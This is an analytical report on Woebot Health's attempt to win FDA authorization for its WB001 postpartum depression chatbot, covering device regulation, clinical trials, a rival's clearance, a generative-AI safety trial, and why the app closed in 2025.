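# Alison Darcy, Woebot and the attempt to win FDA authorization for a therapy chatbot

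## How the FDA regulates mental health software, and where Woebot stood

Woebot was a mental health chatbot for smartphones that used text conversations to lead people through exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), a structured psychotherapy that works on unhelpful thoughts and behavior. The psychologist Alison Darcy introduced it in 2017. Woebot Health, the San Francisco company behind it, said 1.5 million people had used it by September 2024. The company also developed WB001, a prescription version for postpartum depression, which it could sell only with permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that regulates medical devices. The company never obtained that permission, and it shut down the Woebot app on June 30, 2025.

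Darcy trained at University College Dublin and Stanford and led a health lab for the AI researcher Andrew Ng, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' short profile *Alison Darcy*. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) describes the chatbot that came out of this work, which followed a decision tree rather than composing its own replies. It asked users what was going on in their lives and how they felt, then offered a short video or word game that taught an idea from CBT. It introduced itself as something close to a "choose your own adventure self-help book".

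Woebot still used that design in 2024, when Woebot Health's booklet for clinicians, *Woebot, your behavioral health copilot*, contrasted the company's "structured rule-based approach" with generative AI, which writes each reply afresh. Staff writers and clinicians wrote Woebot's conversations. Software that interpreted users' messages flagged worrying language, and the app then offered the user a list of crisis contacts. A reviewer could in principle have read the whole script in advance, which nobody can do with the replies of a large language model.

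Darcy ran Woebot Health at first, but someone else was chief executive for much of the time the company was pursuing WB001. Michael Evers joined in March 2020 and was chief executive by that October, when the company listed Darcy as founder and president. Evers still held the post in May 2023. Behavioral Health Tech's *Alison Darcy*, a speaker listing for a 2024 event, lists Darcy as president, and Woebot Health's *Leadership Board*, a web page marked 2026, lists Darcy as founder and chief executive. Darcy was still close to the regulatory work while Evers was chief executive, and the head of regulatory strategy hired in August 2022 reported to Darcy, not to Evers.

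### Intended use

Under US law a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. Software can qualify because the test is the product's purpose, not its technology, but Congress has excluded software that is meant to encourage a healthy lifestyle and has no connection to disease. The FDA infers a product's purpose from the company's claims and from how the company designs and distributes it, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing paper for the agency's outside advisers.

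How the FDA regulates a chatbot can depend on what the company claims it does, even if the code is identical. If the company advertises that the chatbot "helps you manage stress", it is probably a wellness app, which the FDA generally does not review. Slides by the FDA (2025) give an app that sends daily motivational tips to reduce stress as an example of software that is not a device. If the company instead advertises that the chatbot "treats postpartum depression", it is claiming to treat a disease. The chatbot is then a digital therapeutic, and the company needs FDA authorization before selling it.

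Woebot Health had two products for much the same group of women, but only WB001 was intended as a treatment. The other, "Woebot for Maternal Health", appears in *Making behavioral health radically accessible*, a case study from the Digital Medicine Society, a professional body, with a notice that the FDA had not evaluated it.

How the FDA regulates a product depends on its design and distribution as well as how the company describes it. A company that screened new mothers for depression and then enrolled them in an eight-week course of therapy would have trouble presenting its product as a stress aid.

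### The routes to authorization

The FDA places each type of device in one of three classes according to its risk. Class I devices carry the lowest risk. Their makers must follow general rules, such as registering with the FDA and reporting problems, but most of these devices need no review before sale. Class II devices carry moderate risk, and the FDA can add "special controls", which are requirements specific to that type of device. Class III devices carry high risk and need premarket approval, for which the company must demonstrate safety and effectiveness without relying on the record of an earlier product.

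A new kind of device starts at the top of this scale whatever its actual risk. As the FDA (2023) explained in an order on behavioral therapy software for gastrointestinal conditions, the law automatically puts in class III any device that was not on sale before May 28, 1976. There are two ways to avoid premarket approval:

- **De Novo** is the route for a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device with no earlier equivalent. The company asks the FDA to place it in a lower class and submits evidence that the controls of that class are enough to give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new category, and later products can use the device as a point of comparison.
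- **510(k) clearance** is for a device with such a predecessor, known as a predicate. The company must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, in technology and, where needed, in tested performance.

In 2017, an app for substance use disorder called reSET went through the De Novo pathway. Its maker, Pear Therapeutics, gave the FDA the results of a 12-week trial with 399 patients, according to *Second Thoughts on FDA's Covid-Era Mental Health App Policy* (Mattioli, 2021). Patients who used the app stayed abstinent significantly more often. The De Novo grant created a class II category, computerized behavioral therapy devices for psychiatric disorders, and gave later companies a predicate to cite.

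Palmer and Schwan (2025) criticize this arrangement in *Digital Mental Health Tools and AI Therapy Chatbots*, arguing that once a category exists, newcomers enter it with less evidence even when they work quite differently. They cite the birth control app Clue, which obtained 510(k) clearance in a category that another birth control app, Natural Cycles, had opened, although Clue used a different algorithm and did not take body temperature into account.

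The objection is weaker for therapy software than for birth control. Palmer and Schwan themselves quote the special controls for the psychiatric category, which require a company to supply clinical data that describe a validated model of behavioral therapy for the disorder and validate that model "as implemented by the device". A company that relies on a predicate avoids the work of establishing a new category but still needs a clinical study of its own product.

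People in mental health trials often improve on a placebo, so the FDA typically looks for a randomized trial against a sham or an active control. The sham has to match the real product in everything except the therapeutic element, including how long and how often people use it. For a chatbot, this could mean writing a second one that is equally engaging but provides no treatment. The company also has to choose in advance a measure of improvement that would matter to patients. The main trial meant to support an application is called the pivotal trial, and a company's costs usually rise at this stage.

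WB001 looks like a candidate for 510(k). The existing category covers prescription software that delivers therapy for a specific condition alongside clinician-supervised outpatient treatment. Sternberg (2021), in a trade magazine, described WB001 in nearly the same terms, as an eight-week, prescription-only treatment for one condition, under a clinician's supervision. Woebot Health reported in *Expert Panel on Digital Therapeutics Presents at ASCP*, a post about a psychopharmacology meeting, that Darcy had spoken of working toward FDA "clearance". Strictly, that word means 510(k), though people in the industry use it loosely. De Novo would still have been possible if the FDA had decided that a conversational program raised safety questions that earlier, lesson-based apps did not.

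### The Breakthrough program

WB001 also had Breakthrough Device designation, which it received in 2021. Congress created the present program in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and the statute sets a two-part test. First, the device must provide for more effective treatment or diagnosis of a disease or condition that is life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating. Second, it must meet at least one of four further conditions:

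- it represents a breakthrough technology;
- no approved or cleared alternative exists;
- it offers significant advantages over the alternatives that do exist;
- its availability is in the best interest of patients.

A company can apply well before its pivotal trial. At that stage the FDA asks whether it is reasonable to expect that the device could do better than existing care, and early data can be enough to show this.

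The company gets access to FDA staff, who discuss the development plan with it as the work goes on, can agree on a trial's design beforehand, and give the eventual application priority. The agency may also let the company collect some data after the device goes on sale instead of before, if the balance of benefit and risk allows.

A designated device still needs 510(k) clearance, a De Novo grant or premarket approval, with the same evidence that each normally requires. The designation does not mean the FDA has found that the device works, and it does not by itself allow the company to sell the device. Companies announce designations in press releases, and readers can easily take them to mean more than they do.

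### Enforcement discretion and the pandemic policy

Some software falls between products that are not devices and products that need authorization. It meets the legal definition of a device, but the FDA considers the risk so low that it does not intend to enforce the requirements, a policy it calls enforcement discretion. One of the FDA's examples is an app that offers patients with a psychiatric diagnosis a "skill of the day" to use when their anxiety rises. Unlike a stress-tips app, it is connected to an illness, but it does not deliver a treatment.

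In April 2020 the FDA made this category much larger by waiving 510(k) submissions for software that treats psychiatric disorders. The waiver was to last as long as the COVID-19 emergency, because isolation was adding to psychiatric distress and in-person care had become difficult. The law firm Covington's summary, *FDA Issues COVID-19 Policy for Certain Digital Health Solutions* (2020), gives the terms. Non-prescription products qualified, and companies could also skip registration and certain reports. They still had to test their software, analyze its hazards, protect it against attack, and tell patients to contact a physician before use. The FDA also dropped the special controls for these products, as the professional society RAPS (2020) reported, including the most expensive requirement, prospective clinical data.

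The best evidence that Woebot relied on the policy comes from Mattioli, who compared versions of the company's website. In April 2020 the company promised to help people "feel the best". By that summer it advertised "clinically-validated therapy programs" for conditions from generalized anxiety to postpartum depression and substance abuse. These are treatment claims, which would ordinarily have invited the FDA's attention. Mattioli thinks the timing suggests a causal link but concedes that there is no direct evidence of one.

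Woebot might well have rewritten its website even without the policy. Evers, a new executive, had arrived in March 2020, a few weeks before the policy, and the company was turning toward prescription products. The policy's effect is clearer in the case of the Swedish company Orexo, which had been seeking clearance for three apps and, according to Mattioli, launched all three because of the change.

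In a later disclaimer, quoted by Palmer and Schwan, Woebot Health called its adult app "a non-prescription medical device under FDA enforcement discretion". The company did not specify whether it meant the pandemic policy or the FDA's standing approach to low-risk software, which did not depend on the pandemic. The federal emergency ended in May 2023, but the app stayed in use until 2025, so the pandemic policy could not have covered it the whole time. It is plausible but unproven that Woebot Health relied on that policy for a time.

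### Woebot's two tracks

By 2022 the company was openly running two kinds of product. It offered its app to users without FDA review, by the end mostly through health systems and other partners that handed out access codes. It also had investigational products, which it could use only in research while it gathered evidence for the FDA. These included WB001 and others called Woebot for Mood & Anxiety.

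Woebot Health's *Woebot for Adults Instructions for Use* (July 2024) gives the company's fullest statement about the app. It describes the app as a "general wellness or support tool" and an adjunct to clinical care, which the FDA had not evaluated, cleared or approved, and says patients should not rely on it to treat psychiatric conditions. It also says the company had not yet extensively tested the app for adverse events, though its studies had found none from users' spontaneous reports. Yet it tells clinicians that the app would help patients "manage mood and anxiety symptoms". This wording is cautious but closer to a claim about illness than an offer of stress tips would be, so it is not surprising that the company called the app a wellness tool in one place and a device under enforcement discretion in another. The two labels have different legal meanings, but neither involved an FDA review.

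The notice for the investigational products was stricter. In its October 2024 booklet, Woebot Health stated that Woebot for Mood & Anxiety was an investigational medical device, for use only in clinical trials approved by an ethics board. Yet the booklet was marketing for the app, and its evidence included an internal analysis of a trial of this investigational version, with 255 adults and no control group. Clinicians who skipped the footnotes could easily have thought the two products were the same.

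The company eventually wanted to offer products that were both widely accessible and cleared by the FDA. In the DiMe case study, which cites sources from 2023, it described products "across the full regulatory spectrum", reported 16 clinical trials with more than 1,800 participants, and said it was exploring "novel pathways" with regulators because unmet need might call for products that combined access and clearance. The existing category was for prescription products, so it did not offer that combination. To sell a therapeutic over the counter, a company must also show the FDA that people can use it safely and effectively without a prescriber, and moving a cleared prescription device over the counter would probably require a new submission.

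## What happened to WB001, the postpartum depression product

At the end of 2022 Woebot Health was developing two prescription treatments, according to pharmaphorum's *DTx for women's mental health*, which draws on an interview with the company's chief business officer. One was for depression in adolescents. The other, WB001, had reached its pivotal trial.

Over eight weeks, WB001 taught CBT through smartphone conversations with Woebot. It also included elements of interpersonal psychotherapy, which works on relationships and changes of role. C4TBH's *Program Overview*, an entry in a directory of digital treatments, lists feeding, loneliness and bonding with the baby among the topics a new mother could choose. A CBT exercise might help her question the thought that she was a bad mother, and an interpersonal one might help her work out how to ask her partner for more support. Darcy, Beaudette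 and colleagues' *Anatomy of a Woebot(R) (WB001)* (2023) describes a program that contacted her three to five days a week and chose what to offer next based on her moods, the topics she had chosen and her earlier conversations with Woebot.

On May 26, 2021, Woebot Health announced that the FDA had given WB001 Breakthrough Device designation. The company expected to consult FDA staff as questions came up and to get priority review once it applied. In the announcement, its chief clinical officer, Athena Robinson, called WB001 "clinically-validated". That was premature, since the product was still investigational and its pivotal trial was 18 months away.

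The company chose postpartum depression because the condition is common and many women get no help for it. It cited estimates that up to 20 percent of women who have given birth experience it, that almost 60 percent of women with symptoms are never diagnosed, and that fewer than a quarter of those who screen positive receive follow-up care. Women could take an expensive intravenous drug or antidepressants, or wait a long time for a therapist. With a program on her phone, a new mother would at least not have to arrange childcare. Robinson told an interviewer for Woebot Health's website that 60 percent of Woebot's existing conversations took place between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. These circumstances also fit the legal test for the designation.

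### The first trial

Woebot Health first tested WB001 on 83 women with mild to moderate postpartum depression, in a double-blind trial registered as NCT04576754. The trial enrolled women up to six months after birth and randomly assigned them to WB001 or an interactive educational app without CBT or conversation. According to trials.co, a site that copies entries from the federal trial registry, the main measure was the Hamilton depression scale, on which an interviewer scores the patient's symptoms.

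The company registered this study as "Pivotal Test", so it may at first have hoped to base its FDA application on the trial. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the registry entry, *Pivotal Test*, lists the trial as completed but gives no results, and Woebot Health does not appear to have published them as a separate study.

Darcy and colleagues' profile of the device gives early data on 51 women, in whom WB001 reduced depression and anxiety significantly more than treatment alone. These women may have come from the first trial, but this is doubtful because that trial compared WB001 with an educational app. If they did, the figures leave out 32 of the trial's 83 participants.

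*Expert Review of Medical Devices* retracted the 2022 version of the profile and then republished it because of misnumbered references and 22 duplicate users in a trial with adolescents, according to the journal's *Statement of Retraction*. Neither error affected the postpartum data.

### Woebot for Postpartum Mood and Anxiety

Two published trials tested Woebot on women who had recently given birth, but under a different name, Woebot for Postpartum Mood and Anxiety (W-PPMA). The later version closely resembled WB001, which also lasted eight weeks and combined CBT with interpersonal techniques. Neither trial was registered as a test of WB001, and how far the programs differed is not public, so the results are only indirect evidence about WB001.

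The earlier study, Suharwardy, Ramachandran and colleagues' *Feasibility and impact of a mental health chatbot on postpartum mental health* (2023), was a randomized trial with 192 participants by Stanford obstetricians working with Darcy and Robinson. In *National Academies AI and Neuroscience Workshop*, a set of slides from 2024, Darcy highlighted a 40 percent fall over six weeks in scores on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire that patients fill in themselves. That figure comes from only the 28 women who had at least mild symptoms. The slide gives no figure for a control group, and the fall is hard to interpret without one because many women's symptoms ease in the weeks after birth anyway.

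*Woebot for Postpartum Mood and Anxiety* (Ajayi, Kueper and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, larger trial that analyzed 267 women less than three months past delivery. Of these, 144 got W-PPMA immediately and 123 went on a waiting list for eight weeks. Women with the app used it on a median of nine days over the eight weeks, and most rated it acceptable and satisfying.

W-PPMA did little for depression. Only 97 of the women had even mild symptoms at the start. Among them, scores on a 24-point questionnaire fell by an average of 0.7 points in the W-PPMA group and did not change in the waiting-list group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nine women in each group improved by at least four points. The gap was wider among women who had used the app regularly and completed their questionnaires on time, but it was still not significant after correction for multiple tests, and women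 who keep using an app may differ from those who give up. W-PPMA users reported less stress than women on the waiting list, by about 1.6 points on a 40-point scale, but everyone knew which group they were in, and stress was one of several exploratory measures.

This is weak evidence against the program, because the trial was too small to detect a modest benefit and most participants had little depression to begin with. The researchers had aimed for 450 women, but the sponsor closed enrollment after 296 had consented. Ajayi and colleagues write that the trial had already met its goal for diversity and that the sponsor wanted results sooner. They also mention difficulty reaching the target on time, so slow recruitment probably played a part.

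### The pivotal trial

WB001's pivotal trial, NCT05551195, was meant to be much more rigorous. Woebot Health planned to enroll 210 women at up to 25 sites, in collaboration with the research contractor IQVIA. Half would get WB001 and half an educational app, and all would continue their usual care. Neither the women nor the people assessing them would know who had which app. The main measure was the change in score after eight weeks on a six-item version of the Hamilton scale, which runs from 0 to 22. Secondary measures covered anxiety and the mother's bond with her baby.

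The trial ran from November 16, 2022, to May 10, 2023, and enrolled seven women. trials.co's *Study Evaluating the Efficacy and Safety of a Digital Therapeutic* lists eight sites: three in Florida, two in California and one each in Georgia, New York and Ohio.

The company gave the registry "Internal company decision" as its reason for stopping. That could mean slow recruitment, a change of strategy, or cost, which Darcy later blamed for the closure of the Woebot app. Nothing in the entry suggests a safety problem, and seven women are far too few to show whether WB001 worked. Woebot Health had also planned to follow participants for another six months to see whether any benefit lasted. It withdrew that study before anyone joined, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Six-Month Prospective Follow-Up Study of WB001*.

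The trial enrolled seven women in 25 weeks, a pace at which enrolling 210 would take more than 14 years. That overstates the likely time, because recruitment usually speeds up as sites open, and the registry lists only eight of a possible 25. The company may also have stopped enrolling some time before May 10, since each woman needed eight weeks to complete the program. But even at ten times the pace, enrollment would have taken almost a year and a half.

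The entry criteria made recruitment harder. A woman had to be within 92 days of giving birth, about half the time the first trial had allowed. Her depression had to have started during pregnancy or within four weeks of delivery, and it had to be mild or moderate, with a score between 8 and 12 on the six-item scale. As is common in depression trials, the trial excluded anyone who had ever attempted suicide, had a drug or alcohol disorder in the past year, or had a history of bipolar disorder or treatment-resistant depression.

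The most restrictive rule was probably that a woman already had to be under a clinician's care. Follow-up visits, medication or psychotherapy could count, but the care had to be regularly scheduled or stable for at least four weeks before she started the trial. A woman who became depressed three weeks after giving birth would have had about ten weeks left to find care, stay with it for a month, hear about the trial and qualify.

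By Woebot Health's own figures, most women with postpartum depression would not have met this requirement. If about 40 percent of those with symptoms get a diagnosis, and fewer than a quarter of those who screen positive get follow-up care, then perhaps one in ten would have met it. This estimate is rough because the two percentages may describe different groups of women. But the company had a good reason for the requirement. The FDA's psychiatric category is for software used alongside outpatient treatment, so a trial in women with no other care would have tested a different use.

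Participants also had to attend a screening visit in person, though they could complete later assessments by video or phone. A depressed woman with a baby under three months old therefore had to arrange travel and childcare, which WB001 was supposed to make unnecessary.

Woebot's other trial recruited more easily. The W-PPMA study began recruiting in February 2023, while the pivotal trial was still open, and it also took women in the first three months after birth. It recruited through an existing online platform for pregnancy research, required neither a diagnosis nor current care, and paid up to $175 in gift cards. Nearly 300 women had consented by January 2024. Recruiting online also attracted 580 fraudulent accounts, which the researchers had to remove. Woebot Health could evidently find new mothers who were willing to try its chatbot, but it had much more trouble finding women who met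 the pivotal trial's conditions and would come to a clinic.

### MamaLift Plus

A rival company, Curio Digital Therapeutics of New Jersey, got a similar product through the FDA. Its MamaLift Plus is also an eight-week prescription program for mild to moderate postpartum depression, based mainly on CBT, but it teaches through a fixed series of lessons, videos and exercises instead of a chatbot. The FDA gave it 510(k) clearance on April 22, 2024, according to the agency's letter, reproduced in Innolitics' *MamaLift Plus* (2024). Curio called it the first prescription digital therapeutic authorized for the condition, a distinction Woebot Health had hoped to win for WB001.

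Curio recruited for its pivotal trial between April 18 and May 24, 2023, so the two companies' trials overlapped by about three weeks. *Evaluating the Efficacy of MamaLift Plus Digital Therapeutic Mobile App* (Malladi, 2025) describes a study that Curio ran entirely remotely.

| | WB001 | MamaLift Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Clinicians' referrals, trial sites and online methods | Social media advertisements |
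| Screening | Visit to a trial site | Online questionnaire, then an interview with a mental health clinician |
| Time since birth | Up to 92 days | Up to three months |
| Existing care | Required | Optional |
| Control group | Educational app | Sham app without CBT |
| Main measure | Change on the six-item Hamilton scale | Improvement of at least four points on a questionnaire that patients fill in |
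| Enrollment | 7 of 210 planned, in 25 weeks | 141 of 210 planned, in just over five weeks |

Curio enrolled women nearly a hundred times as fast as Woebot Health, and another 637 people completed its screening questionnaire after the trial was full. The most likely causes of the difference are Curio's advertising, its remote screening and the lack of any rule that participants already be in care. Curio's interviewers also diagnosed women as part of the trial, so women whom the health system had missed could take part. The time limit after birth cannot explain the difference because it was practically the same in both trials.

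In the group that used MamaLift Plus, 86.3 percent of women improved by at least four points on the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, a ten-item questionnaire, compared with 23.9 percent in the sham group. Curio had expected figures closer to 60 and 40 percent.

The true effect may be smaller. The main measure relied on the women's own reports, and Curio did not check whether they had guessed which app they had. Curio planned for clinicians to rate all 141 women on the Hamilton scale at the end, but only 43 completed that interview. Their scores improved by 12.1 points with MamaLift Plus and 9.4 with the sham. The difference was not statistically significant, but only ten of the 43 were in the sham group, so the comparison could easily have missed a real effect. Malladi and the other authors all worked for Curio and held equity or options in it.

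The summary of the application acknowledges several of these weaknesses and adds that nobody tracked what usual care the women received, even though the FDA cleared the product for use alongside such care. The FDA accepted the trial anyway. The summary argues that the two groups' results were so far apart that plausible corrections for the missing data and the early stop would not change the conclusion.

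Curio stopped at 141 women, two-thirds of its target, to meet a deadline for responding to the FDA. The agency had received its application on November 22, 2022, according to the database entry *K223515 MamaLift Plus* (2024). That was six days after WB001's pivotal trial began and five months before Curio started recruiting for its own pivotal trial. The application process took 517 days.

So the FDA was willing to clear an app for postpartum depression based on a small, remote trial with a self-reported main measure. A quick study was possible for this condition and by the prescription route, and Woebot Health's recruitment trouble came at least partly from its trial's design. It is harder to judge how free the company was to choose another design, because its discussions with the FDA are not public. The agency may have asked for the Hamilton scale or for participants already in care. It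 may also have wanted more evidence from a chatbot, whose conversations vary from user to user, than from a fixed course of lessons. Curio showed the FDA that its app resembled Somryst, an insomnia program also built around lessons, and WB001 would have been a less obvious match.

Curio's success does not indicate that WB001 would have passed its own trial. The closest evidence is the W-PPMA study, which found no clear effect on depression, but most of the women in it were not depressed.

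The clearance came 11 months after Woebot Health ended its pivotal trial. It gave later companies a predicate for postpartum depression, so they no longer had to rely on one for insomnia or addiction. Woebot Health would still have needed a completed trial to use it for WB001.

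## Why Darcy closed the app, and how well her explanation fits the record

In April 2025 Woebot Health emailed its users that it would shut down the app on June 30. They could download their conversations until then, and the company promised to anonymize all account data after July 31, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025).

Darcy's explanation appeared in early July, in an interview with Mario Aguilar of the health news site STAT. As Aguilar summarized it in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (2025), Darcy blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for authorization, which had been a problem even before the company began working out how to add generative AI. Generative AI raised another difficulty, because the FDA had not told developers how to test and validate products built on large language models (LLMs). The summary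 line of STAT's *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down* (2025) also attributes to Darcy the broader claim that AI is moving faster than the FDA can regulate it.

Darcy's complaint about cost applies to the rules-based product, while her complaint about guidance applies to a generative product that Woebot Health never sold. Neither directly explains why she closed the app, which had been available for eight years without FDA review.

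### The cost of the FDA route

Darcy's complaint about cost fits WB001 fairly well. The planned pivotal trial was a large expense for a startup that could not yet sell the product. But Woebot Health had raised $90 million in July 2021, two months after the Breakthrough designation. It has not published what it spent on FDA work.

The timing fits Darcy's account less well. The company stopped the pivotal trial of WB001 in May 2023, two years before it closed the app, and never explained why. It does not appear to have started another, so its spending on FDA evidence had probably fallen by 2025. Curio's remote trial of MamaLift Plus also suggests that Woebot Health could have run a cheaper study than the one it planned.

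The company was cutting back elsewhere that spring. On April 5, 2023, the British charity Racing Welfare (2023) told its users that Woebot would stop serving the UK on April 24. Woebot Health therefore left the UK and ended its main trial within about five weeks of each other. The FDA has no authority in Britain, so a general need to save money may explain both decisions, although Britain's own medical device rules could have played a part.

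The attempt to win FDA authorization did affect the app indirectly. Woebot Health gave up its mass audience partly to pursue the authorization, which it never got. While the app was still running, Darcy told the Swiss magazine Schweizer Monat in *People are more willing to disclose to an AI* that it was no longer free to everyone on the App Store "because we are working with regulators in the United States". She also chose to sell through healthcare providers because she wanted to avoid the kind of consumer business that profits from keeping people on an app. "We have to hope that this is a business model that works out," she said.

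### Why a chatbot built on an LLM is harder to test

Woebot's lines were all written in advance, so clinicians could review every one. Darcy explained on Woebot Health's website in early 2023 that, for programs meant for clinical use, the company also rated how closely the conversations followed the therapy they were supposed to deliver. The software could still misread a user's message and choose the wrong branch of the conversation, but the user would then see a line a clinician had approved.

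An LLM writes a reply by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word, usually with some randomness, so the same message can produce different replies. Each reply also depends on the conversation so far. Testers can therefore only sample what the LLM might write. They have to decide how many conversations to examine, which kinds of user to simulate, who should grade the replies and how rare dangerous mistakes must be. A company that guesses wrong about what the FDA expects may have to repeat an expensive study.

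The model can also change after the study ends. Most startups rent a model from a larger company, which may update or withdraw it. If a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, the maker must normally file a new submission with the FDA. A rules-based chatbot changes only when its owner edits it.

Woebot Health's own experiment with generative AI relied mainly on text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model hosted by Microsoft. OpenAI released the model in November 2022 and withdrew it from its own service in January 2024, about 13 months later. Curio's application for MamaLift Plus took 17 months. A company that had applied with a product built on text-davinci-003 could have lost its model before it got an answer. On this point, Darcy's claim about the speed of AI is convincing.

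Darcy was also right about the lack of guidance, at least in a narrow sense. By mid-2025 the FDA had published general advice on AI in medical devices, but none on how to test a therapy chatbot built on an LLM. Its outside advisers didn't discuss such a product until that November, according to the law firm Orrick's *FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025). But a company can ask the FDA for feedback on its plans before guidance is published, and Woebot Health was already in close contact with the agency about WB001. The company's questions to the FDA about generative AI, if it asked any, are not public.

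### Woebot's trial of a generative version

The company did research despite the lack of guidance. In July 2023 Darcy announced on Woebot Health's website that the company had registered a trial comparing a generative Woebot with the existing kind. It tried 11 LLMs while preparing for the trial. Campellone, Flom and colleagues reported the results in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (2025).

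In October 2023, researchers recruited 160 US adults for a two-week trial and randomly gave 81 a generative version of Woebot for Mood & Anxiety and 79 a rules-based one. Both versions had few features. They asked how the user felt and why, then helped the user challenge a negative thought or write down things to be grateful for.

Participants never interacted with the LLM directly. Woebot's filter for worrying language stopped any message it flagged from reaching the LLM. Another filter caught off-topic messages, including attempts to make the model ignore its instructions. The prompt included instructions not to diagnose or give medical advice. Woebot also checked replies for harmful content, banned words and formatting errors before showing them to the user. Before the trial, testers posed as 42 invented users and found no violations.

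| | Generative | Rules-based |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction at the end (8 to 32) | 23.5 | 24 |
| Bond with Woebot at the end (1 to 5) | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Problems that Woebot summarized correctly, according to users | 98% | 69% |
| Days of use | 10 | 9 |
| Conversational exchanges per person | 267 | 342 |

Participants liked the two versions about equally, but the generative one was much better at understanding their problems. Darcy wrote in a March 2024 post for Woebot Health that most people in both groups thought they had the generative version. She suggested, among other things, that people find it empathic when a chatbot checks whether it has understood them, even if it has not.

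The trial produced no serious adverse events and no adverse events related to the device. After the trial, members of the study team read all 2,207 of the model's replies and found none that gave medical advice, offered a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question, but they marked four as undesirable. Three were in Spanish, to a user who had written in Spanish. The fourth was to a user who had said only that they were hungover, and it suggested that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". None of the rules covered that reply, so it passed the review. The 100 percent success rate that Campellone and colleagues report therefore depends heavily on which rules they chose.

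The trial also produced too few replies to rule out rare mistakes. By a standard statistical rule, finding no failures in 2,207 replies is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about one in 740. Participants received an average of 27 generated replies each, so if 100,000 people used the program in the same way, it could produce about 3,700 bad replies in two weeks without contradicting the trial's results. This calculation assumes that replies are independent, but mistakes may well cluster in difficult conversations. The trial excluded people who had attempted suicide in the past year or had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent, the people a bad reply could harm most.

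The trial also could not show whether the generative version relieves depression or anxiety, because it was short, was too small for reliable comparisons, and had no group without a chatbot. Darcy writes in her post that symptoms fell in both groups with no difference between them, a result that Campellone and colleagues leave out of their paper. When the company launched the study, the psychologist Linda Michaels told the Institute for Public Accuracy, in *Artificial Intelligence for Mental Health?*, that user satisfaction is "a fairly meaningless metric" for judging treatment. Her objection is fair if the trial is used as evidence of benefit, but Campellone and colleagues present it as a study of safety and user experience. According to VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026), Dartmouth's Therabot was the first generative chatbot to show clinical results in a published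 trial.

The lack of guidance may explain why Woebot Health did not sell a generative product, but the company would have needed another reason to stop selling its rules-based one. Users were about as satisfied with the rules-based Woebot as with the generative version, and Darcy suspected that LLMs would improve engagement more than the therapy itself.

### Insurance and the bankruptcy of Pear Therapeutics

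Darcy may have closed the app because too few customers were paying. Pear Therapeutics, whose reSET app opened the FDA's psychiatric category in 2017, had shown that authorization doesn't solve this problem. Pear obtained FDA authorization for three products for substance use disorder, opioid use disorder and insomnia. Investors valued it at about $1.6 billion in 2021, when it arranged to go public. It filed for bankruptcy in April 2023 and sold its assets for about $6 million. Its chief executive, Corey McCann, wrote that clinicians would prescribe the products and patients would use them, but insurers could still refuse to pay.

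Woebot Health ended WB001's pivotal trial about a month later. No public evidence connects the two events, but anyone deciding that spring whether to keep paying for the trial would have known that the field's best-known company had just failed despite having three authorized products.

US insurers have established ways to pay for drugs and for therapists' time, but prescription software fits neither well. Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65, began paying for some FDA-authorized mental health software only in January 2025. Few new mothers have Medicare, so the change would have helped WB001 mainly if private insurers had done the same.

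The unreviewed app had a different source of income. By October 2024 the company was offering health plans a monthly subscription to distribute Woebot to adults and teenagers, according to Woebot Health's *Payer Woebot for Adults Informational Booklet* (2024). An insurer could buy Woebot for its members even though the FDA had not authorized it. The number of insurers that did so and the price they paid are not public.

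Weak insurance coverage and the FDA problem Darcy complained about make each other worse, so the weak coverage doesn't refute her complaint. Drug companies can afford expensive trials because insurers usually pay for drugs that succeed in them. A wellness app can get by on a modest income because it needs no pivotal trial. A company making a prescription chatbot has to pay for the trial but can't count on insurers to cover the product.

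Suppose, hypothetically, that authorization costs $20 million and a company has an even chance of getting it. To justify the expense, the company must expect a successful product to earn at least $40 million in profit. If insurers pay for only 40 percent of prescriptions, it needs to fill enough prescriptions to have earned $100 million with full coverage. Halving the cost of authorization or doubling the share of paid prescriptions would reduce that $100 million equally.

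A cheaper trial may not be enough, however, because a small, quick study like Curio's can satisfy the FDA and still leave insurers unsure whether the benefit lasts or the product saves money. If insurers had reliably covered the product, Woebot Health might have been able to afford the same FDA requirements, so it is hard to put all the blame on the agency.

### Competition from general chatbots

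OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, two weeks after WB001's pivotal trial began. It was free and would discuss almost anything. OpenAI did not offer it as a treatment, so it did not need FDA authorization. *Real-World Use of a Mental Health AI Companion* (Callahan, Tanner and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly half of people had used a general LLM for mental health support in the past year, although such figures depend heavily on who is surveyed. Woebot, meanwhile, still required an access code.

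Yara AI, a startup that made a therapy app built on generative AI, faced the same competition. Fortune (2025) reported that many of its potential users relied on ChatGPT and similar products. But Yara was tiny, with less than $1 million in funding and a few thousand users, and its founder, Joe Braidwood, shut it down in 2025 largely because he thought the app could not be made safe enough for people with serious mental illness.

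The evidence that competition contributed to Woebot's closure is circumstantial. The company has not published usage figures for its last years, and the organizations that paid for Woebot could not easily send patients to ChatGPT instead. Competition does help explain the timing, though, because general chatbots were a much greater threat in 2025 than in 2023. The lack of a clear way to get a generative Woebot authorized was also a much greater threat by then. A general shortage of investment is a less likely cause, since digital health companies raised $6.4 billion in the first half of 2025, according to Rock Health's *2025 half-year funding* (2025).

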